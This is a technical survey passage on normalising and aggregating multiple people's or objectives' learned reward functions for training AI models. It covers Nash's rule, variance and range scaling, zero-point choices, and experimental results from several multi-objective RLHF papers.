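Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of scaling in the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. An individual normalisation scales each person's rewards independently of everyone else's before they are added together. A collective normalisation may also depend on other people's rewards. Relative utilitarianism is individual, while Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule are collective, because the weights they imply depend on the compromise that everyone's rewards together make possible.

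Individual normalisation is simpler, because a designer can calculate each person's scale once and keep it when new people join. But a fixed weighted sum doesn't give someone more weight when they are ending up with almost nothing. When the efficient frontier is a straight line, as in the running example, every such rule either picks one end of it or scores every point on it equally.

The range from worst to best is only one possible scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare several in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They mostly discuss moral theories, but the problem is formally the same for people. They judge each scale by "equal say", the principle that parties with equal standing should have equal influence over decisions.

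Dividing by the distance from the average option to the best one fails this test. Suppose one person values nine options at 1 and a tenth at 0, while another values one option at 1 and nine at 0. The distance from average to best is 0.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the second, so the first person gets nine times the weight. Dividing by the distance from worst to average has the opposite bias. Armstrong nevertheless finds the average-to-best scale the most appealing, because an agent's job is to move from a random policy to the best one.

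Normalising by the full range treats these two people alike but favours anyone who sorts options into just two groups. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Lying is at the bottom of the second theory's scale, so range normalisation treats it as comparable to billions of lives of agony. Under range normalisation, Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

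Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance normalisation, which divides each person's rewards by their standard deviation across the options, a measure of how far the values spread around their average. For example, if one person values five options at 1 and five at 0, and another values one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5, their ranges are equal but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.22. Variance normalisation therefore gives the second person's rewards about 2.2 times as much weight as the first person's, so that a few extreme options don't leave the second person's ordinary preferences with too little weight.

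The drawback is that the designer has to decide how much each option counts towards the spread. In the running example, if A, B and doing nothing count equally, the standard deviations are 0.47 for person 1 and 0.43 for person 2. The weighted sum favours A whenever person 2's standard deviation is more than 0.8 times person 1's, so the rule always chooses A. If A is listed twice, perhaps because two versions of it differ only in wording, the standard deviations become 0.50 and 0.38, and the rule always chooses B. The copy would not affect range normalisation.

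Armstrong considers a related failure a big worry. Suppose a system first observes whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. It can now follow different plans in the two cases, so it has more policies to choose from, and the variances can change even though nobody cares about the star. The best, worst and average values do not change. He concludes that the range, though simplistic, has the best formal properties. A commenter on the post argues that the variance is more practical because a designer can estimate it from a sample of options, while searching a huge set for its extremes is often infeasible and open to exploitation.

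Whichever measure designers use, they must also choose which options to apply it to. A "narrow" method normalises separately for each decision, and a "broad" one over all the decisions that might arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method can produce cycles. With only two options, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other 0, so adding the scores is equivalent to a majority vote. If three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

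A narrow method, like a separate zero point for each decision, ignores how much more one decision can matter to someone than another. So does rescaling rewards separately for each prompt, as some training methods do. A broad method avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how often each kind of request will arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the broad method as a standard for what is right, not a procedure for making decisions, so they accept that people will often be unable to apply it.

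## How is the product maximised when the rewards are learned from comparisons?

To apply Nash's rule to a trained system, a designer estimates each person's reward function from their comparisons, calculates each policy's average reward for each person, and looks for the policy with the largest product of gains. The result depends on the order of these steps and on the zero point from which gains are measured, which cannot be learned from comparisons.

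### Averaging before multiplying

When a system randomises between outcomes, a designer could either multiply the two people's rewards in each outcome and then average the products, or average each person's rewards and then multiply the averages.

In the running example, policy A gives the two people rewards of 1 and 0.2, with a product of 0.2, and policy B gives them 0 and 1, with a product of 0. If the system chooses A with probability x, the average product is 0.2x, which is largest when the system always chooses A. The product of their average rewards is x(1 − 0.8x), which is largest at x = 0.625.

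Nash's rule multiplies people's average rewards, because the points in a bargaining problem are lists of expected values. Multiplying the rewards outcome by outcome instead would give the system no credit for choosing B, because person 1 gets nothing from B. Yet choosing B is the only way to raise person 2's reward above 0.2.

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) take the geometric mean of the users' total rewards in each run of a task, and then average over runs. In their example, one policy gives two users (1, 0) half of the time and (0, 1) otherwise, while another always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy ranks higher under Nash's rule, but Fan and colleagues prefer the second because the first is unfair in every run and looks fair only on average.

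Both users expect more from the lottery, so this objective can be inefficient, selecting a policy that is worse for everyone in expectation. Averaging the plain product instead of the geometric mean can be even worse. A policy that gives both people 1.6 half of the time and 0 otherwise has an average product of 1.28, which is higher than the product of 1 from giving both of them 1 for certain, although each person's expected reward is only 0.8.

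The difference between combining people's rewards before and after averaging depends on what counts as one outcome. If an outcome is a single response, combining first requires every response to satisfy everyone. If it is a year of separate responses, each person's total will usually be close to its expected value, so the two methods nearly agree.

### Why the search is easy with a known environment

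If a system follows one policy with probability t and another otherwise, each person's value is the average of their values under the two policies, weighted by those probabilities. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The sum of everyone's log gains is therefore concave over randomised policies, so any local optimum is also global.

Fan and colleagues, citing a 2022 result by Mridul Agarwal, Vaneet Aggarwal and Tian Lan, note that designers can compute the best randomised policy efficiently when they know the rewards and how actions lead from one situation to another. The unknowns are the shares of time spent on each action in each situation, and the constraints on them are linear.

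Another approach is to solve a series of weighted-sum problems, giving each person a weight of 1 divided by their current gain. At x = 0.5 in the running example, the gains are 0.5 and 0.6, so the weights are 2 and 1.67. Policy A then scores 2.33 and B scores 1.67, so the system should choose A more often. At x = 0.75, the weights are 1.33 and 2.5. A scores 1.83 and B scores 2.5, so the system should choose B more often. The answer to each weighted-sum problem is always to choose A or always to choose B, except when x already maximises the product and the two policies tie. The designer therefore has to mix the answers, because the latest one alone would be a poor compromise.

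### Why step-by-step learning fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion, in which the best total reward from any situation is the reward for the best next action plus the best total from the situation that follows. A system can therefore work out what to do in each situation without considering unrelated ones.

When the system maximises the product, the best choice between A and B depends on what each person gets on other occasions. Suppose the system faces this choice on only half of all occasions, and on the other half person 1 gets 1 and person 2 gets 0 whatever the system does. The values are now 0.5 + 0.5x and 0.5(1 − 0.8x), and their product is largest at x = 0.125 instead of 0.625. The choice between A and B is the same as before, but person 1 now does well elsewhere, so any further gain is a smaller percentage increase in person 1's value.

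Combining rewards within each run also requires memory. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair over time, it needs a record of who got their favourite last week. In a more formal example, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The system then picks one user to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. If it remembers who received the first reward, it can leave that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. If it uses only the current situation, it picks the right user with probability 1/n. When it picks the wrong user, that user ends up with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0.

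Nash's rule doesn't need memory here. If the system leaves out a user at random, each user's expected total is 1/n + (1 − 1/n) = 1, as high as with memory.

Fan and colleagues prove that their objective is also much harder to maximise. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case, even in a deterministic environment. They show this using a system that receives indivisible items one at a time and decides who gets each one. A good policy for this task would solve the problem of dividing the items, which was already known to be hard. Under Nash's rule, the system can draw lots for each item and only expected values count, so the items can be treated as divisible.

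The practical method, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates each user's future rewards for each action. Before choosing, it adds the rewards each user has already received to these estimates, then picks the action with the highest combined score. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, including one where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. An agent that maximised a weighted sum neglected swords. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, it switched to gathering swords and ignored gems, while the agent trained with the geometric mean kept roughly the same balance as before. The method was only approximately independent of scale, because they added a small constant to every total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and a fixed constant matters less as the rewards get larger.

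### Estimating each party's rewards

Fan and colleagues assume that the system observes each user's rewards. Zhong and colleagues start from comparisons, each labelled with the party that made it. They describe each prompt and response by a list of d numbers, φ, which could come from the inner layers of a language model. Party m's reward is

R_m = θ_m · φ + C0,

where θ_m lists how much the party cares about each feature, and C0 is the same positive constant for everyone.

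With many features, a party's own comparisons may be too few to estimate θ_m well. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that all parties care about the same small number r of underlying qualities, each a combination of features, and differ only in how they weigh them. For example, the qualities might be humour, caution and detail. The method then has four steps:

1. **Fit the rewards.** Find the shared qualities and the parties' weights that make all the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Everyone's comparisons help to identify the qualities, while each party's own comparisons determine its weights.
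2. **Measure the uncertainty.** Around each party's estimate, draw a confidence set of parameters that are also plausible. The set extends further in directions that the party's comparisons covered poorly.
3. **Score each policy pessimistically.** Calculate the geometric mean of the parties' values, using the lowest plausible value for each party.
4. **Choose the policy with the highest score.**

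Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 2 for each of two parties, give or take 0.1, and another has 2.2 for each, give or take 0.5. The pessimistic products, which use the low end of each estimate, are 1.9² = 3.61 and 1.7² = 2.89, so the method chooses the first policy. This protects against choosing a policy that looks good only because nobody has compared responses like the ones it produces.

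Pessimism can also shift the balance in favour of someone whose rewards are uncertain. If the method deducted 0.1 for uncertainty from person 1's value under every policy in the running example, x would rise from 0.625 to 0.675.

### The error bound

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the geometric mean under the chosen policy falls short of the best available one by at most a constant times

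C* √[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each. The factor C* measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. If n quadruples, the bound halves.

The term with d is the error from estimating the shared qualities. It is divided by M because all parties contribute to the estimate. Without sharing, the corresponding squared error for each party would be of order d/n, so sharing improves the guarantee when r² is much smaller than both d and M. Zhong and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of C*√(r/n). Their bound is larger than this by a factor of √r even when the r² term dominates it.

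The result requires the parties' tastes to vary enough to reveal all r qualities, and the comparisons to cover all the features. It also assumes that the researchers know which party made each comparison and that people answer honestly.

Zhong and colleagues derive the same bound for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, and conclude that the choice of rule mainly affects the social goal, not the difficulty of learning the rewards. But the constants hidden in the bounds can differ. For the product, the proof multiplies the average error in the parties' values by the ratio of the largest possible value to the smallest. A large C0 brings this ratio close to 1 but also makes the product behave like a sum. The guarantee is weakest when values are near zero, where the product differs most from the sum.

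The guarantees for the product also compare the result only with deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. If the running example were a single prompt, the best deterministic policy under the product rule would be to choose A, the only single option with a positive product. The restriction matters less when there are many similar prompts. A system that follows A on five of eight equally common prompts and B on the other three achieves x = 0.625 without randomising.

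### The simulation

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties, three equally common situations and nine possible actions, which makes 729 deterministic policies. The parties formed three clusters of eight with similar tastes. On average, the actions gave each cluster the following rewards, before adding C0:

| Action | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
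| 1, in the first situation | 3.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1, in the other two situations | 3.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each action had 24 features, but only three of them affected anyone's reward. Every party compared each of the first eight actions with action 9 in each situation. Half of the parties supplied n comparisons and the other half supplied 2n, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000. The simulation ran 100 times for each n.

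The method was compared with three others. One estimated each party's rewards independently, without looking for shared qualities. The other two fitted a single reward function to all the parties' data. Of these, one counted every comparison equally and the other gave every party the same total weight.

The new method came closest to the best geometric mean at every sample size. The independent method improved with more data but remained behind. Both pooled methods fell well short, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to using one reward function that cannot represent three clusters with different tastes. Giving every party equal weight did not close the gap. Although the new method was not maximising the sum or the minimum, its policies also came closer to the best value of each than those from pooling all comparisons equally.

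Part of the advantage over the independent method came from more accurate reward estimates. With 150 comparisons per party, the average error was 0.399 for the new method and 0.622 for the independent one. With 3,000, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225. The value of pessimism is less clear, because none of the three alternatives used it and the researchers did not test the new method without it. The data also covered every action evenly, whereas pessimism should help most when coverage is uneven.

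The simulation was built to suit the method. The rewards depended on three shared qualities, and the method was given that number. With real language models, researchers would have to choose the number themselves, and they couldn't score every possible policy. Zhong and colleagues describe the gap between their stylised experiments and practical language-model training as an open problem.

### What the constant does

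Since comparisons cannot reveal C0, the guarantees that Zhong and colleagues prove hold only for the value that the researchers have chosen. They used 8.5 in the simulation, but any constant above about 4.75 would have met their condition for keeping values positive. Recalculating the best policy from the average rewards in the table shows how much this choice matters:

| C0 | Actions in the three situations | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
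|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 to 17.9 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 17.9 to 37.9 | 1, 1, 3 | 2.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Above 37.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

The last three columns show average rewards without C0. At 8.5, the best policy gives each cluster its favourite action in one situation. At 20, cluster 2 no longer gets its favourite action and would be better off with the neutral actions 5 to 8. At 40, the method becomes utilitarian and always chooses cluster 1's favourite. All three versions would fit the comparisons equally well.

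The constant also makes large differences between policies look small. At C0 = 8.5, the best policy has a geometric mean of 9.22, about 1% higher than the 9.11 for always choosing action 1. Yet always choosing action 1 leaves two of the three clusters worse off than the neutral actions would.

### Shifting one party's rewards

Adding the same constant to both parties' rewards matters less in the three-option example that Zhong and colleagues use to motivate their method. The rewards to parties 1 and 2 are (1, 0) for party 1's favourite, (0.5, 0.5) for the middle option and (0, 1) for party 2's favourite. If both parties' rewards rise by c, each favourite has a product of c(1 + c) = c² + c. The middle option's product is (0.5 + c)² = c² + c + 0.25, which is always 0.25 higher.

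This stability disappears if only party 1's rewards rise by c:

| Constant added to party 1 | Party 1's favourite | Middle option | Party 2's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The table shows each option's product. The product is 0.25 + 0.5c for the middle option and c for party 2's favourite, so party 2's favourite is chosen when c is more than 0.5. This is party 1's worst option, even though party 1's preferences and comparisons have not changed. If the system could randomise, the outcome would change gradually, and party 1 would reach its worst outcome only at c = 1.

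Such shifts can also come from the features, even when everyone has the same C0. Adding the same vector v to the features of every option leaves the differences between options unchanged, so the probabilities of all comparison outcomes stay the same. But it adds θ_m · v to party m's reward for every option, and this amount varies with the party's tastes.

For example, adding 3 to the first feature of every option in the simulation would raise cluster 1's rewards by about 3 and leave the other clusters' rewards unchanged. With C0 still at 8.5, all values would remain positive. But the best policy would no longer use cluster 1's favourite action in any situation, and cluster 1's average reward, measured as before, would fall from 0.83 to −0.5. A language model's features have no natural zero, so a common C0 is not neutral between clusters.

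### Subtracting a baseline

Zhong and colleagues also describe a version that avoids the problem by using Nash's rule, with a separate zero point for each party.

If the zero point is the value of a baseline policy, a party's gain is

θ_m · (average features under the new policy − average features under the baseline).

Comparisons measure differences between options, and the gain depends only on those differences. C0 therefore cancels, and adding the same list of numbers to every option's features doesn't change the gain. In the simulation, maximising the product selects actions 1, 2 and 3 in the three situations, whatever C0 is, with either a neutral action or action 9 as the baseline.

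Zhong and colleagues prove their error bounds for the version with C0. Extending the bounds to gains over a baseline would take some care, because those gains can be close to zero, where the existing proof gives its weakest guarantee. With little data, there may be no policy whose lowest plausible gain is positive for every party. The designer would then have to collect more comparisons, keep the baseline or accept a risk that someone ends up worse off.

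### Related methods

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, avoid the need for positive values by using exponentials instead of a product. For N people with rewards r_i, their combined reward is

(1/α) log[(e^(αr_1) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N].

As α approaches 0, the rule approaches the average reward, and as α approaches minus infinity, it approaches the smallest reward. The paper describes the rule as having translation independence and contrasts this with the scale independence of the product.

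Unless it is the plain average, their rule is translation-independent only when everyone's rewards shift by the same constant. In the running example with α = −1, the rule ranks A above B, but adding 1 to person 1's rewards reverses the ranking. The rule therefore still requires comparing the zero points of people's rewards, and it also depends on the units.

Park and colleagues combine rewards within each run and then average, as Fan and colleagues do. This produces a single reward function that works with ordinary training methods, but it loses the benefit of randomising between people's favourites. In the running example, the rule always chooses A at α = −1.

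The rewards can first be adjusted in two ways. One, attributed to Zhong and colleagues, subtracts each person's lowest reward before multiplying. The other would divide each reward by the person's lowest reward before applying the exponential rule. With division by any baseline, the result still depends on where the person's zero is set, and the method fails if the baseline is zero or negative.

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) fix the free constant by requiring every reward function to have the same average value, C, under a known baseline policy. Unlike a common C0, this removes the effect of shifting the features. The value of C still matters, because each factor in a product of these rewards would be C plus one person's gain over the baseline. The product would match Nash's rule only if C were 0, but Xiong and Singh require rewards to be non-negative, so C is normally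 positive.

The paper's main contribution is a faster way to optimise the family of rules that includes the product. The algorithm starts with a target, such as all lists of values whose combined score is at least some level. In each round, it finds the direction from the current average values to the nearest point in the target, then solves a weighted-sum problem with weights based on that direction. The final policy is an average of the policies from all rounds. Developers can approximate each weighted-sum solution by combining the output probabilities of models already trained for the separate goals, without retraining a model when the weights change.

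Like most developers, Xiong and Singh penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They subtract the same penalty from every value before combining the values. Even a product would then depend on the scale of each person's rewards, since doubling one person's rewards would make the penalty smaller relative to those rewards.

The experiments tested the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour instead of different people's rewards. They covered the minimum and the power-mean rule with an exponent of 0.5, but not the product itself. With the exponent of 0.5, the new method came closest to the target in nine of ten comparisons. However, two of the three competing methods maximised weighted sums, which is a different target.

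The third competing method combined the rewards for each response directly, after replacing every negative reward with 0. It came last in nine of the ten comparisons. Xiong and Singh suggest that this replacement removes the training signal, since a reward raised from −5 to −1 still counts as 0.

### Preferences without reward functions

All these methods assume that a reward function can describe each party's preferences. Some people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no reward function fits such a cycle. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues take each pair of options and average the parties' probabilities of preferring one to the other. They then look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that has at least an even chance of being preferred to any alternative.

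This needs neither units nor zero points, but it loses the product's protection for people who are doing badly. Zhong and colleagues show that the result agrees with the utilitarian rule when there are two parties and their preferences fit Bradley-Terry reward functions.

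## What happened when such rules were used to train models?

Few experiments that trained models with these rules combined different people's rewards. Two exceptions are Zhong and colleagues' simulation with 24 parties and an experiment in *Policy Aggregation*. The language-model experiments all combined qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one shopping system combined business measures such as clicks and sales.

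This limits what the experiments can show about fairness. Nobody is treated unfairly if a model gives up some conciseness for accuracy, and a developer can decide how much each quality should count. Unlike Nash's rule, most of the methods also combine each response's scores before averaging over responses. This order suits qualities, because a model that is helpful but harmful half the time, and harmless but useless the rest, is not a good compromise. The experiments are more informative about how to handle the arbitrary zeros and units of learned rewards, a problem that also arises when combining people's reward functions.

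### Multiplying the scores as they stand

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tested the simplest version of the product rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each of 12 principles, such as toxicity, factuality and sycophancy. Williams fitted a separate preference model to the comparisons for each principle, then tried seven ways of combining the models' scores into one reward for training, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the geometric mean.

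Williams lists scale invariance as an advantage of the geometric mean, citing Kaneko and Nakamura. But their theorem concerns gains over an origin, while Williams's formula multiplies raw scores and doesn't provide for negative ones.

Every rule produced a better model than training with a single preference model did. But when GPT-4-Turbo compared versions of GPT-2-medium, a small and very old model, the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise". The rules also did about equally well at predicting which responses people prefer.

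This doesn't show that the rules are equivalent. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, so a response that scored well under one rule would often score well under the others. The tests also measured which response was better overall, which may not reveal how evenly a model satisfies the 12 principles.

### Rewards relative to a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give each reward a zero by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt. They replace the reward r with

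log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference's reward, and then add up the results for the different qualities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms therefore ranks responses by the product of these probabilities. If the judgements of each quality are independent, this product is the probability that the response beats the reference on all of them.

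For example, suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but multiplying the chances gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced response scores higher after the rewards are transformed.

The logarithm comes from the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. If γ = 1 and u is the logarithm of a probability, the multiplier is the probability itself. Improving a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% then raises the multiplier by a factor of only 1.01, compared with 10 for raw rewards.

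Subtracting r_ref cancels any constant in the rewards, even one that differs between prompts, so the method has translation independence but not scale independence. Suppose one response ties with the reference on both qualities, which gives a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Another scores 1 above the reference on helpfulness and 1 below it on harmlessness, which gives 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20. Halving all the harmlessness rewards raises the second product to 0.73 × 0.38 = 0.28 and reverses the ranking. Less consistent harmlessness annotators could have the same effect, because their fitted rewards would be smaller.

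The reference also acts more like a target than a fallback such as Nash's disagreement point, because Wang and colleagues recommend using a response that is good but achievable. Increasing a reward that is already far above the reference adds little. Far below the reference, log σ(t) is close to t, so the method behaves like a sum, and a very bad score on one quality does not rule a response out.

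In their experiments, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reference was a variation on "I can't answer that", and the helpfulness reference was the 85th percentile of rewards for 64 responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The transformed rewards produced larger improvements than a plain sum at every penalty strength. Models trained on the plain sum usually did badly on one of the two qualities, and they got worse when training moved them far from the original model.

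The transformation also helped, though less, when Wang and colleagues trained for only one quality. Part of its benefit therefore comes from reducing the incentive to push scores very high on an imperfect reward model, an effect that doesn't depend on combining rewards.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions in economics. Under these conditions, an extra unit of a good is worth an enormous amount to someone who has none and almost nothing to someone who has plenty. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β, and a third setting that controls how quickly returns diminish. With the setting they chose for this, a reward r becomes

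log(1 + r − τ) above the threshold, and β(r − τ) below it.

If every reward is above its threshold, adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the terms 1 + r − τ. Each term reaches zero one unit below its threshold, so the result depends on the unit used to measure reward. The formula also softens the Inada conditions, since its slope just above the threshold is 1 instead of infinite.

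The researchers transformed only the harmlessness reward and then added the ordinary helpfulness reward, so the experiment did not test a product. They chose β = 2 and τ = 0 by trying several values. With the threshold τ fixed at 0, adding a constant to the learned reward would change which responses receive the extra penalty, even though the reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and compared it with a version trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the new model's responses in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) report the same main results in a workshop version of the paper.

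The researchers also tested the parts of the formula separately. Replacing the logarithm with the ordinary reward made the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. Keeping the logarithm but removing the extra penalty below the threshold caused a severe drop in helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. The extra penalty therefore seems to have mattered more than the logarithm, the part that resembles a product.

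### Rewards relative to other samples

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, the usual version adds them, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Rewards that vary more within the group therefore dominate the training signal. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

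In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) standardise each reward separately within the group before adding them. In the example, both correlations become 0.71. They prove that a positive affine transformation of any reward leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, so the method has both scale and translation independence, and nobody has to choose a fallback. Because it adds the rewards instead of multiplying them, it gives no extra weight to a quality with low scores. The method amounts to normalising variance separately for each prompt, so if the responses in a group are almost equally good on one quality, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences between them.

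Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the untrained base model:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
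| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO increased readability but reduced accuracy in all three models. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. MO-GRPO prevented this. With Qwen, it barely changed either score, yet the judge strongly preferred its translations. The judge was apparently responding to something the scores don't measure, so its preferences are only indirect evidence about how well the method balances the two scores.

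In a simpler test, a system had to choose among 50 options using three rewards with very different amounts of noise. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. But the three rewards ranked the options identically on average, so the test required learning from noisy rewards but not compromising between them.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance shopping system that uses a product at the same stage. For each request, the system generates 32 lists of items, and reward models score each list on clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. The system rescales the scores on each objective so that the worst list gets 0 and the best gets 1, raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001, and takes a weighted geometric mean of each list's scores. This is close to a weighted Nash rule with each objective's worst outcome as its zero point, except that the worst outcome is taken from the 32 generated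 lists rather than from all possible lists.

The ByteDance team compared this rule with GRPO and with GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding them, as MO-GRPO does. The figures show how much higher the new lists scored than those of the existing system, as a fraction of the old score:

| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.077 | 0.313 | 0.287 |
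| GRPO | 0.075 | 0.261 | 0.206 |
| GDPO | 0.149 | 0.252 | 0.105 |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, and GDPO did best on clicks, but the results varied too much from day to day to rank the methods reliably. The scores also came from reward models instead of real shoppers, and a higher score does not always mean higher real sales. In another of the team's comparisons, training with a single reward model gave a larger estimated gain in sales value than training with several (33.7% against 28.7%), but a smaller real increase in sales per user (1.41% against 2.63%). The trial with real shoppers also replaced several parts of the old system at once, so it does not show how much the geometric mean contributed.

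### Bargaining over each training update

A developer can also apply Nash's rule to each change in a model during training, instead of to the final policy. Navon and colleagues proposed this in 2022 for networks that learn several tasks, under the name Nash-MTL. It works as follows:

1. For each objective, calculate the gradient g_i, which lists how quickly its average reward changes as each of the model's parameters changes.
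2. Estimate the objective's gain from an update Δ as g_i · Δ, the gradient multiplied by the step. Making no update gives every objective a gain of 0, and this is the fallback.
3. Among all updates of a fixed small size, choose the one with the largest product of gains. This update is a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights proportional to 1/(g_i · Δ), as in Nash's rule.
4. Apply the update, recalculate the gradients and repeat.

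Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient, and multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't affect which update has the largest product. Each update therefore doesn't depend on the reward's scale or on any constant added to it, and no one has to choose a zero point.

The final model, however, can depend on where training starts and which path it takes. In the running example, let a and b be the probabilities that the system follows policies A and B; otherwise it does nothing. Then V1 = a and V2 = 0.2a + b, and the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.2, 1) at every point. Gradient bargaining raises a by about 0.77 for every 0.63 it adds to b. It stops when a + b = 1, because no further update can help both people.

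| Starting policy | Final probability of A | V1 | V2 | Nash's choice with the starting policy as zero point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.625 |
| A 80% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.925 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The method still needs a fallback, and it uses the starting model as one. Even with this fallback, its result can differ from that of Nash's rule. The result also depends on how the parameters are scaled, because the scaling determines which updates count as equally large.

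Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Nash-MTL on language models alongside eight other existing methods and one of their own. On mathematics problems, the models were rewarded for a correct answer, a clear step-by-step layout and brevity. Most runs used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm.

With two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL's accuracy fell at least 0.10 from its peak as its answers became shorter and clearer. Nearly all the other methods had the same problem. With Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved accuracy, brevity and clarity, while a plain sum's accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. When Lu and Jiang repeated the tests with GRPO, all ten methods again lost accuracy on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of rule.

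They also used REINFORCE to train a model to follow instructions:

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |

Nash-MTL did not even achieve a higher product of the three averages, which was 0.41 compared with 0.45 for the plain sum. Its helpfulness also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 compared with 0.03. These measures are crude, though. Helpfulness was the number of words, up to 150. A response counted as concise if it was shorter than the average response so far in training, so the standard for conciseness shifted as the model changed.

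Accuracy can fall even when every update is supposed to help every objective, because this holds only for very small updates based on exact gradients, while real training takes larger steps based on samples. Lu and Jiang found a similar problem with the plain sum. They calculated how each quality's reward varied with the total across responses to the same prompt. If the two tend to rise together, a small update that raises the total should also raise that quality. For accuracy on the mathematics problems, this relationship was almost never negative during training, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. The gradients of the different objectives also rarely pointed in opposite directions.

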